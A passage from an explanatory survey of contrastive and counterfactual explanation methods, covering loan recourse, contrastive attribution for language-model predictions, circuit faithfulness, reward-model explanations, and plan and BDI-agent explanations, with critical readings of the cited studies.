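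Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations from models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated obesity levels, and predicted heart disease. Each participant rated 12 explanations, and each explanation got about 24 sets of ratings. When asked whether the explanations were understandable, plausible and satisfying, people leaned towards yes, but not strongly, with averages of 1.87, 2.15 and 2.18 respectively on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no).

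Liedeker and colleagues then compared the ratings with seven standard metrics, including the number of features changed and the distance from the original input. Across all 85 explanations, six of the metrics had almost no correlation with overall quality (less than 0.1 in absolute value). The seventh, which measures how clearly the changed input belongs to its new class, had a correlation of 0.31. Combining metrics didn't reliably help.

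The results differ between datasets in ways that the overall figures don't show. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. This is correct only if they reversed the rating scale before calculating the correlations. Otherwise, the preferences run the other way. In either case, a high score on the same metric can be a good sign in one dataset and a bad sign in another. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, but a metric would need a strong relationship with human ratings to replace human judges.

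The method Liedeker and colleagues used, which looks for plausible changes, found a valid counterfactual for fewer than half of the test cases in each dataset, and participants rated only the valid ones. To someone seeking an explanation, this low success rate may matter as much as the more prominent results.

In two experiments with more than 330 participants, summarized by Choudhury and colleagues, Greta Warren and colleagues found that people predicted a system's outputs more accurately after counterfactual explanations than after causal explanations or none. The counterfactual explanations were easier to interpret when they changed only categories, such as a type of job, than when they changed both categories and numbers.

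Explanations that improve people's predictions don't necessarily satisfy them more. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes research in which satisfaction depended heavily on whether the explanation seemed fair and whether people felt able to act on it. Nor does preferring an explanation reliably show that it improves people's predictions. Robeer's 2018 thesis, *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning*, which developed foil trees, reports that 121 participants preferred contrastive explanations to non-contrastive ones and were more willing to act on them. The foil-tree explanations were 78% shorter, so participants may have preferred them partly for their brevity, and greater willingness to act on an explanation is an advantage only if the explanation is right.

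### Changes that nobody could make

The most common objection to these methods is that the nearest change may be impossible. In one example generated by DiCE, a person in a 1994 census dataset would have had a higher income if they got married, presumably because married people in the data earned more. In another, a defendant would have got bail if he had been white. Mothilal and colleagues reply that users or experts can hold such features fixed, and that a filter can remove combinations that break known causal rules, such as gaining a degree while getting younger.

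But a feature the person can't change can be the most important part of an explanation. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people contest decisions as well as adapt to them. The bail example gives the defendant no useful advice, but it is valuable evidence of discrimination, which a system that showed only changes the defendant could make would hide. A counterfactual can also reveal a mistake. If an applicant is told that she would have got the loan without the missed payment on her record, and she never missed one, she has grounds to appeal. So the usefulness of an explanation depends on whether the person wants to meet the model's criteria or challenge its decision.

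Even a change the applicant could make may be bad advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that counterfactual explanations describe the features people need to end up with but not the actions that would produce them. Changing one feature often changes others. Suppose the loan applicant would use a quarter of any extra income to pay off her debt. Her score would then rise both from the higher income and from the lower debt, so she would need to earn only about £8,600 more instead of £12,000. Karimi and colleagues propose looking for the smallest action that would change the decision, counting its effects on other features.

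This requires a causal model of the applicant's finances, which a bank rarely has. Wachter and colleagues had argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and that someone checking a record for errors doesn't need one, because a mistake in one entry needn't affect the others. Each position seems right for its own purpose. The nearest input is a fair answer to "what would the program have done?", but a bank that presents it as advice also makes a claim about the applicant's life.

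The bank's advice also implies that it will judge her next application in the same way. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) points out that such advice usually assumes that only the applicant will change, not the model. If the bank retrains its model while she is paying off £7,500, she may pay it all off and still be refused. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites evidence that, even without retraining, a change that works on one model may fail on another that is just as accurate.

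Other changes are implausible because no real input looks like the result. This problem is worst for images, where a change too slight for people to see can alter the label. Researchers search for such changes to fool image classifiers, and Wachter and colleagues note that this search is mathematically almost the same as finding a counterfactual. Explaining that a photo would have been labeled "cat" if certain pixels had been imperceptibly brighter would be faithful to the model but useless. Dhurandhar and colleagues reduce the problem with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal images. It rebuilds strange images badly, so they add its error in rebuilding the changed image to the penalty.

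The more recent *Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the classifier itself, training it so that the nearest counterfactuals are more plausible. The paper's measure of implausibility fell by about 10% on three of five real-world tabular datasets, the kind banks use, but did not improve significantly on the other two. The explanation remains faithful because it describes the new model, but a bank would have to retrain its model to use this method.

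However, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* that people learned an abstract task better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. The two groups didn't differ in how well they felt they understood the explanations, so asking users which kind helps them could miss the difference. The result may not hold for loan applicants, who have many more expectations about what is plausible than people have in an abstract task.

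### Near to the model or near to the person

A counterfactual found by running the actual model is correct about that model. Mothilal and colleagues make this argument against explanations that rely on a simpler imitation of the model, and the same criticism applies to foil trees. But the counterfactual shows only that a certain change would have altered the output. The questioner may have had a different change or output in mind.

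This is a mild problem for the loan, because there is only one foil and personal weights can bring the reported change closer to what the applicant would actually do. The problem is harder for the invoice, where the employee might have expected "low" or "high". Choudhury and colleagues' weights describe preferences among ways to reach an outcome that everyone already wants, so learning which changes an employee finds easy wouldn't reveal which label they had expected. Asking the employee would answer that question, but if that isn't possible, a system needs evidence about people's expectations. One approach is to predict the foil from choices people have made themselves.

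## Why a language model wrote one word and not another

GPT-2 completes the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig (2022) used this example in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* to show why a question about a language model's next word needs a foil, an alternative word to compare it with.

The usual way to explain such a prediction is attribution, which scores each input word by how much it contributed to the output. Ordinary methods tend to score the word just before the prediction highest, here "from". This is reasonable, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and so excludes most of the vocabulary. But "from" doesn't explain why GPT-2 wrote "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", which fit the grammar just as well. With "crying" as the foil, the word that matters most is "dog", since crying is less typical of dogs. With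 "walking" as the foil, it is "stop", since people are more likely to want a dog to stop barking than walking.

Choosing a word settles its part of speech, number, tense and meaning at once, and ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all of these. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) adds that tokens with the same meaning often compete for probability. A model may give "large" a low probability only because some of the probability went to "big", and an explanation of "large" alone would partly describe that competition.

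### Subtracting the foil

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Yin and Neubig applied three existing attribution methods to the difference between two scores. Below, q(t) is the score of the target (their word for the fact), q(f) is the score of the foil, and xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents input word i inside the model.

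The contrastive gradient norm is

‖∇ᵢ(q(t) − q(f))‖₁

The gradient, ∇ᵢ, measures how fast the score difference changes when each number in xᵢ changes slightly. The double bars mean the sum of these slopes' absolute values, so the result shows how strongly a word affects the choice but not in which direction.

Contrastive gradient × input keeps the direction. It multiplies each slope by the matching number in xᵢ and adds up the products:

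∇ᵢ(q(t) − q(f)) · xᵢ

A positive result means that the word favours the target, and a negative one that it favours the foil.

Contrastive input erasure blanks out word i and runs the model again, which gives new scores qᵢ(t) and qᵢ(f):

(q(t) − qᵢ(t)) − (q(f) − qᵢ(f))

Erasure is slower because it needs a separate run for every word, but it measures the effect of removing a word, which the gradient methods only estimate.

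The invented scores below show how erasure works. The last three columns give the ordinary result for "barking" and the contrastive results against each foil.

| Word erased | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | Ordinary | Against "crying" | Against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 7 | 8 | | | |
| from | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 6.5 | 7 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| stop | 7.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

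Erasing "from" lowers the scores of all three candidates by 4 points. Ordinary erasure therefore ranks it as the most important word, but it makes no difference in either contrast. David Lewis's good friends were likewise a reason to go to Monash but no reason to prefer it to Oxford. "From" would matter if the foil were "bark", because the explanation would then have to account for the "-ing" ending.

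*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) summarizes the contrastive approach as the target's attribution minus the foil's. This is exactly right for erasure and gradient × input, but the gradient norm requires subtracting the foil's slopes from the target's before adding up their absolute values. If a word's slopes are 2 and 0 for the target and 0 and 2 for the foil, both norms are 2 and their difference is 0, even though the word affects the choice. Subtracting first gives slopes of 2 and −2, and a norm of 4.

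Yin and Neubig applied the same methods to machine translation. A program translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French had written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener", and its next word was the polite "votre". Ordinary attribution highlighted only words in the English sentence, which doesn't mark politeness. With the familiar "ton" as the foil, the explanation also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the polite forms already in the translation.

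### Grammar, guesses and groups of foils

Yin and Neubig tested the methods on predictions for which they already knew the relevant evidence. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is paired with "Many teenagers were helping herself". The word "teenagers" determines which pronoun is correct, so a good explanation of "themselves" rather than "herself" should rank it first. An explanation scores 1 if it ranks the word first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on.

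Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations did better overall, especially when the evidence was far from the predicted word. Their detailed results for GPT-2 cover 11 sets of sentence pairs, and in four of these the evidence was nearly always right next to the predicted word. Averaging the scores separately for those four sets and the other seven shows that the advantage depends on this distance.

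| Method | Evidence adjacent: ordinary | Evidence adjacent: contrastive | Evidence further away: ordinary | Evidence further away: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | .77 | .63 | .47 | .59 |
| Gradient × input | .96 | .72 | .39 | .63 |
| Erasure | .64 | .56 | .57 | .71 |

Ranking the words at random would score .62 when the evidence is adjacent and .53 when it is further away. These figures are high because the sentences are short.

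The ordinary version of gradient × input scored almost perfectly in the adjacent cases, but a method that always picked the preceding word would also do well there. When the evidence was further away, the ordinary version did worse than random ranking. The contrastive version's lower score in the adjacent cases is still a weakness. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word "this" rules out the foil "mice", so a contrastive explanation should find it.

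The test also assumes that GPT-2 relies on the word a grammarian would cite. If GPT-2 had picked "themselves" because of some other cue, a faithful explanation would have highlighted that cue and scored badly.

Yin and Neubig then tested whether explanations helped people predict GPT-2's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They gave 4,000 answers, 800 for each type of explanation. GPT-2 had given the correct word the higher probability in half of the cases, so always picking the correct word would give an accuracy of 50%.

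| Explanation shown | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions improved the students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over the ordinary ones, or 12 to 13 answers in 800, which is barely statistically significant. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is probably when people most need an explanation, the students did about as well as chance with every type of explanation. They rated contrastive erasure useful far more often than ordinary erasure, but their guesses improved only slightly.

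Finally, Yin and Neubig looked for foils that call for similar explanations. They took a set of common words and explained each one against 10,000 foils, using 500 sentences per word. A clustering algorithm then grouped the foils whose explanations relied on similar parts of the sentences. When the target was "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". When the target was "man", one group contained words for lifeless things, such as "ship", "acid" and "glass". When the target was "black", one group contained colours and another contained mostly nationalities and places.

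This helps with the problem of countless foils, because a single explanation about gender may cover all the feminine pronouns. But Yin and Neubig published only selected examples, with no measure of how coherent the groups were overall. Some of the groups they show, such as one for the target "five", consist mostly of common words like "the", "to" and "a".

### Score differences in newer models

Researchers still measure the difference between two tokens' scores, including in models much newer than GPT-2, partly because a single score means nothing by itself. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that GPT-2's raw score for a target token is around −100, and that an attribution of this number would explain an arbitrary offset. Subtracting the score of the foil (the alternative token) removes the offset.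 The difference also determines how much more likely one token is than the other. A token that scores 2 points higher is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely.

The foil can be more than one token. When there is no obvious foil, *Every Component Is a Lookup* subtracts the average score of the whole vocabulary, which contrasts the token with all the others at once. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, subtracts the average score of the two most likely wrong answers. The answers in that study are mostly 1, 2 or 3, so those two usually make up the rest of the contrast class.

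Score differences are also standard in research on circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a particular task. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The fact is "Mary" and the foil is "John". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, measure how much of the difference between two such answers a proposed circuit preserves when the rest of the network is disabled:

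faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the score difference, N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every part disabled. If "Mary" leads by 4 points in the whole network, by 3 with only the circuit working and by 0 with everything disabled, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

To disable a part, researchers often replace its activity with the activity it would have had on a different prompt. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of this prompt largely defines the task. If it contains a random name in place of one of the original names, the circuit is for choosing the right name *over a random one*, which is a different task from producing the right name. Two research teams could therefore find different circuits for the same word in the same sentence and both be right, if they used different foils.

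*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses the foil to find the circuit itself. The method runs "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately and subtracts one internal representation from the other to get a direction that distinguishes the two answers. It then compares the model's activity on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The parts whose activity changes along that direction belong to the circuit. This comparison answers what Miller called a bi-factual question, since the model answers both prompts.

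Such methods work best when the answer is a single token. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which tests whether circuits stay the same when someone rephrases the prompt, uses only the first token of longer answers, such as some countries' names. If "United States" and "United Kingdom" both began with the token "United", their score difference would be zero.

### Explaining mistakes on real tasks

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied score differences to mistakes that language models make on standard tests. They collected 926 failures in instruction following, agent tasks, mathematics and programming by small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. For each failure, they looked for the first token that made the answer go wrong. Four large language models proposed candidates, and people checked those that at least two models proposed.

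Tan and colleagues used as the foil the model's highest-ranked alternative token that would have led to a correct answer. If none of the model's ten most likely tokens would have done so, they looked at the top ten of a stronger model, and if those failed too, they chose a foil by hand. This method suits a developer who wants to fix a mistake, but a user might have had a different alternative in mind.

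In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", the smallest model wrote a comma. An attribution comparing the comma with the foil "and" showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had not counted against writing one. It clearly did in a model about seven times as large. The most common pattern across all four kinds of test was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. On average, blanking out about two of the highest-ranked input tokens was enough to stop the model from making its mistake, which is good evidence that the explanations were faithful.

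The method covered only about a fifth of the failures, mainly because Tan and colleagues often couldn't find a suitable foil. The lack of one excluded about two-thirds of the failures in following instructions and in agent tasks. A small model will sometimes fail whichever token it writes next, so no single word caused the failure. In a check on 12 cases, they tried three other foils for each and found that, on average, 7.5 of the ten most influential tokens stayed the same. This suggests that they could relax the requirement for a suitable foil, though the choice of foil still affected the results.

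Many of the mathematical mistakes remained unexplained. One model, when calculating 1.0175²⁰ (about 1.41), wrote "0" instead of "1" after "1.4". The mistake probably lies in the calculation rather than in the weight given to any input word, so Tan and colleagues think explaining it may require tracing individual neurons.

For most of the tests, Tan and colleagues also turned off the written reasoning that newer models produce before they answer. When they turned it back on for 21 of the instruction cases, 16 gave the same results, but in four the model took a different route, and those cases needed a different target and foil. In a long chain of reasoning, the decisive token may come well before the answer, or the mistake may build up over several steps. They suggest that future work contrast phrases or steps.

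### From words to whole answers

Whole answers are far too numerous to list as foils, and Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, don't try to. Their method, CELL, alters the prompt until the model gives an answer that differs from the original in a specified way. It looks for a new prompt x that solves this problem:

minimize f(x₀, x), subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here x₀ is the original prompt, LLM(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, and f counts the edits. The scoring function g measures how much the new answer differs from the original in the specified way, such as how strongly it contradicts the original or how much less helpful it is. The score must reach the threshold δ.

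CELL divides the prompt into pieces of a few words, blanks some of them out, and has a smaller language model fill the gaps. It sends the altered prompts to the model being explained, scores the answers, and continues from the most promising prompts until one passes the threshold or it reaches its limit on calls. In one example, a model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by suggesting that political trends are complex. Without "right-wing" in the question, it gave the opposite answer. In another, a model gave an informative answer about the most important part of its job but not about the worst part.

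Someone has to choose the scoring function, even though the user doesn't have to write a foil. Choosing the function amounts to choosing a contrast class, such as "any answer that contradicts this one", from which the search picks a member. That class suits a user who got a "yes" and expected a "no", but a user who expected a different kind of "yes" would need another function. Like the methods for loans and invoices, CELL favours small changes, so it may find an answer the user never had in mind.

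Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 prompts about moral questions, using the versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. CELL found a less preferred answer for 88% to 95% of the prompts, depending on the model and the length of the pieces. It found contradictory answers less often, for 58% to 79% of the prompts, and these took edits equal to between a fifth and a third of the prompt's length.

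They also compared CELL with asking a language model to rewrite the prompt so that it would elicit a contradictory answer. CELL's prompts led to contradictions 75% to 85% of the time, while the language model's rewrites did so 12% to 15% of the time. Part of the gap arises because CELL tries many prompts and checks each answer for contradiction, while the other method made only one attempt. Another language model judged which prompts stayed closer in meaning to the original, and it chose CELL's more often, though by a much smaller margin.

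A model that draws tokens at random may contradict itself even when it gets the same prompt twice, so a contradiction that follows an edit may also be due to chance. CELL's rate of contradictions was higher at the most random settings than at the least random one, as one would expect if some were due to chance. Running the original prompt several times would show how often the model contradicts itself without any edit.

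Luss and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. They cite the expense, and argue that the obvious test, asking people to predict a language model's answer, wouldn't work because people can't do it. But Yin and Neubig avoided this difficulty by having people choose between two words, and an experimenter could also have them choose between two answers.

### Two answers that both exist

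The foil is easier to handle when someone has already written it. This is the case for a reward model, a program that scores answers so that developers can train a language model to write higher-scoring ones. The scores come without reasons, so *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Both answers come from existing collections of answer pairs, and the reward model's scores determine which is the target and which is the foil.

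The explainer describes what the target does more than the foil, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". He and colleagues train it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes sample explanations, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 new pairs.
3. Another language model adds the described behaviour to the foil and removes it from the target, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both edited answers.
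4. The explainer learns to favour explanations for which the addition raised the foil's score and the removal lowered the target's.

In one pair, the prompt was "Why can cattle fly?" The target, which scored 7.06, began by saying that they can't. The foil, which scored 0.30, rambled about cattle before saying that they aren't naturally capable of flight. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the foil raised its score to 3.03, and removing the direct answer from the start of the target lowered its score to 5.75. Both edits changed the scores in the direction the explanation predicted, though the addition closed only about 40% of the gap. The foil also implied that cattle have wings, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

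He and colleagues measured success mainly by the share of explanations that passed in both directions, using 300 new pairs with three explanations for each. The table compares the explainer based on Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o and with an earlier method by Junqi Jiang and colleagues, which chooses from a fixed list of attributes such as clarity and correctness.

| Reward model | Fixed attributes | GPT-4o | Explainer before step 4 | Explainer after step 4 |
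|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 23.1% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Learning from the reward model's reactions helped in every case, but more than half of the explanations still failed in at least one direction. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because a change of any size in the right direction counts.

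In a separate test, another language model used each explanation to guess which answer had scored higher. For FsfairX, it guessed correctly 91.6% of the time. So an explanation can correctly identify a difference between two answers, and even help someone tell which scored higher, when that difference had no such effect on the score. Lipton's condition requires the difference to be a cause as well, and only the editing test checks for that.

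The explanations describe the reward model and can expose its faults. One prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. The target gave a step-by-step solution ending in 24, while the foil just stated that the answer was 4. Both were wrong. The explainer attributed the target's higher score to its step-by-step presentation, and the edits confirmed this. Adding steps to the foil raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the target lowered its score by 3.6.

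He and colleagues used explanations like this to find superficial features that reward models score too highly, such as padding and polished wording. They added these features to worse answers and trained the reward models to keep scoring the better answers higher. On a test of resistance to such features, FsfairX improved from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. RM-Mistral improved by a similar amount, but Skywork, which had started higher, gained only about one point.

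## Why an agent chose one course of action and not another

Some AI systems store their goals and options in a form that people can read. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An agent carries out actions itself, and some agents choose them from plans a designer wrote beforehand. The task description determines what else such a system could have done, so an explainer doesn't have to look for foils among trillions of possible sentences.

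The system still has to handle users who don't say what they expected. It can ask them, and then work out what would have followed from that alternative, or it can give an answer that covers every alternative it recognises.

### Planning again with the user's foil

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) ask the user for the foil. Their example is a warehouse with six shelves, where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move one pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Only one robot fits at a shelf. A robot has to prepare each destination shelf, which it can't do while carrying a pallet. In the planner's solution, Tom prepares both shelves and gets out of the way while Jerry carries both pallets. The plan takes 20.0 units of time.

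A user might notice that Tom stops at shelf 6 early on, right beside the second pallet, and wonder why he doesn't pick it up. The system answers in five steps:

1. The user chooses a type of question from a menu and fills in the details, here why Tom doesn't load the second pallet at shelf 6.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, which is that Tom must load that pallet there.
3. It writes the constraint into the planning problem by adding a marker that becomes true only when Tom has loaded the pallet, and making the marker part of the goal.
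4. The planner solves the altered problem.
5. The system shows the new plan beside the original, with the differences and the costs highlighted.

The new plan takes 23.5 units, so the user's idea would have added 3.5. The user only has to specify one action, and the planner works out the rest. If the answer raises another question, the user can ask it, and the system adds another constraint.

The comparison shows how much worse the foil is but not why. A patient user can find out by reading the two plans. Tom must prepare shelf 1 before he picks anything up, so he goes there, comes back for the pallet and makes the same trip again. Jerry waits at shelf 5 for 11 time units because shelf 6 isn't free until Tom has taken the pallet away. Lipton's difference condition requires causes like these, and Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that users of their system must work them out themselves.

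The planner can also satisfy a constraint without answering the user's question. When Krarup and colleagues asked why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, which no pallet needed, the new plan added a detour for him to prepare it and then continued as before. This doesn't tell the user whether preparing shelf 4 could ever have been useful.

The comparison is true of the planning problem, but it doesn't explain how the planner arrived at its plan. Planners often return a plan that isn't the best one. In tests with randomly generated questions, adding a constraint to one of the harder problems often produced a better plan than the original, in one case cutting the total time from 256 to about 171. In such cases, the answer to "Why this plan rather than that one?" is that the planner hadn't found the better one, and Krarup and colleagues think the system should say so.

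The constraint typically added less than four seconds to the planning time. But the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 test questions. The system can then only report the failure, so the user can't tell whether the foil was impossible or the planner needed more time.

### What people ask about a plan

Krarup and colleagues chose their question types by finding out what people ask. They showed three animated plans to 15 people with no background in planning. The plans showed a family crossing a river, parcels travelling by truck and plane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote 168 questions.

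| What people asked | Questions |
|---|---|
| Why the plan includes an action, rather than leaving it out | 75 |
| Why it uses one action rather than another that they named | 35 |
| Why it leaves out an action | 17 |
| Why an action comes at this time rather than another | 14 |
| Why two actions come in this order | 10 |
| Anything else, such as how the planner works | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues counted the first five rows as contrastive, which makes 151 questions, or 90%. But when a question had no stated foil, they took the foil to be the absence of the action, so a bare "Why did the truck go there?" counted as contrastive automatically. The 90% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people have a foil in mind.

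Only 35 questions, about a fifth, named an action that the person had expected instead. In one of these, the person named the expected action in a second sentence: "Why did Son swap with Fisherman?... Fisherman should pick up Daughter". Another 17 named an action missing from the plan, which also indicates something about what the person expected. Most of the others gave the planner little information about what the person expected.

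For the 75 questions in the top row, the system forbids the action and has the planner find the best plan that doesn't use it. "Rather than not" covers a vast number of alternatives, and the planner picks one of them. It may not be the one the user had in mind, but then the user only has to ask another question. The planner failed most often on questions of this kind. It found no plan for 30 of the 120 in the tests, perhaps because some of the forbidden actions were essential.

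In a second study, 20 volunteers used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the differences and costs highlighted, and the other half saw only the two plans side by side. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. Krarup and colleagues report an extremely small probability that the difference was due to chance, but to get a number that small they must have treated each person's several ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty. Both groups could ask contrastive questions, so the study is evidence for the highlighting rather than for contrastive explanation. Some participants also wanted reasons, which a comparison of two plans doesn't supply. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

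### An agent that fetches coffee

In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) draws the reasons directly from the agent's plans. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent explicitly records what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and which plans it has adopted.

In his example, the agent's task is to get coffee. Its options form a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches either into steps that the agent must all complete or into options from which it chooses one. At the top, it chooses among three kinds of coffee:

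- Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card. The agent gets a card (its own or a colleague's), goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee.
- Office coffee is free and decent, but Ann has to be in her office. The agent goes there, takes a coffee pod and makes the coffee.
- Shop coffee is good but expensive, and requires money. The agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.

On this occasion Ann is out. The agent has money and its own card, and it could borrow a colleague's. It picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full explanation has six factors:

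1. It had the goal of getting kitchen coffee.
2. It had its own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

These are desires, beliefs and "valuings" (preferences), the terms in which people explain their own actions, according to the psychologist Bertram Malle.

Winikoff treats a foil as a filter on this list. If the user asks why the agent took its own card *rather than a colleague's*, the filter removes every factor that applies equally to both. It removes factor 1 because the agent would have been getting kitchen coffee with either card. It also removes factors 3, 4 and 6 because they concern the choice of the kitchen, which is higher up the tree than the choice of card. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

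The filter also removes the conditions for any earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's rules of conversation, under which someone who asks about one action implies that nothing before it was surprising.

Unlike most explanations of a neural network, this one is faithful, because the agent does choose its actions by working through the tree. But the preferences it lists may not mean much, because the method infers one whenever an option was available and the agent didn't take it. "I preferred my own card" therefore adds little to the fact that the agent chose it. Winikoff notes that designers can make such answers more precise by adding the values behind each choice to the tree.

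### When the user names no foil

If the user asks "Why did you pick up your own card?" without naming a foil, Winikoff's method finds all the valid foils, works out the answer for each, and gives every factor that appears in at least one of those answers. The explanation includes the answer the user wanted as long as the foil they had in mind is valid.

A valid foil is meant to be something the agent didn't do but could have done in place of the fact. Checking this directly would require searching through the possible sequences of actions, so Winikoff substitutes two conditions that the method can check on the tree:

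- The lowest goal that the fact and the foil have in common must be one where the agent chooses between options.
- The fact and the foil must each be a possible first action of their own option.

Picking up its own card has three valid foils: borrowing a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop isn't valid because it isn't the first step there. Going to the kitchen isn't valid either, because the agent does that after getting a card, not instead. Applying Winikoff's formulas to the three foils gives these answers:

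| Factor | Rather than a colleague's card | Rather than going to Ann's office | Rather than going to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of getting kitchen coffee | | yes | yes |
| Had its own card | yes | yes | yes |
| A staff card was available | | yes | yes |
| Ann was not in her office | | yes | yes |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | yes | yes | yes |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | | yes | yes |

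The union contains all six factors, so it is the same as the full explanation. A user who names nothing gets all six, instead of the two they would get by naming the colleague's card.

The filter is part of the problem because it lets too much through. Neither Ann's absence nor a preference for one card over another is a reason to choose the kitchen over the shop, but both appear in the answer about the shop. The formulas keep every option the agent rejected at or below the point where fact and foil diverge, even if it is unrelated to the foil. A stricter filter would cut that answer to four factors, but it wouldn't shorten the union, because each of the six factors is relevant to at least one of the three foils. This is a small example of Lipton's argument about "rather than not".

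The union is much shorter for some other actions. Suppose the agent got a card only after reaching the kitchen. Picking up its own card could then no longer be the first action of the kitchen option, so the only valid foil would be the colleague's card, and the union would have two factors. The rule therefore tends to shorten the union least when the user asks about the start of a plan, when the most alternatives are open.

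Questions about later steps can have the opposite problem. "Why did you go to the kitchen?" has no valid foils in the original tree, because going to the kitchen always comes after getting a card, so the rule, applied literally, gives an empty answer. The rule assumes that users ask about the first thing that surprises them, and anyone who expected the agent to go to the shop should have wondered about the card. But someone who starts watching when the agent is already on its way to the kitchen could easily wonder why it isn't going to the shop.

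The valid foils are also limited to what the designer put in the tree. If a user expected the agent to wait for Ann, the answer will neither mention waiting nor indicate that it is missing. An agent run by a language model has no such tree. Winikoff suggests that one could build a graph of an agent's observed behaviour and ascribe beliefs and intentions to it, as other researchers have done for plain why-questions. The explanation would then be an interpretation of the agent, which might not be faithful.

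Winikoff tested how much shorter an explanation becomes when it addresses a specific foil. He generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, and for every action that had valid foils, he compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for each foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing, so the difference in length increased with the size of the full explanation. The procedure in the extended version of the paper shows that he recorded the answers for each foil separately and never combined them across foils. The measured reduction in length therefore applies when the agent knows which foil to address.

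### Foils from conflicts between arguments

Foils can also come from argumentation systems, which represent a case as a set of arguments, record which arguments attack which, and work out which can be accepted together. In *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, Borg and Bex (2021) use these attacks to find a foil when the user doesn't state one.

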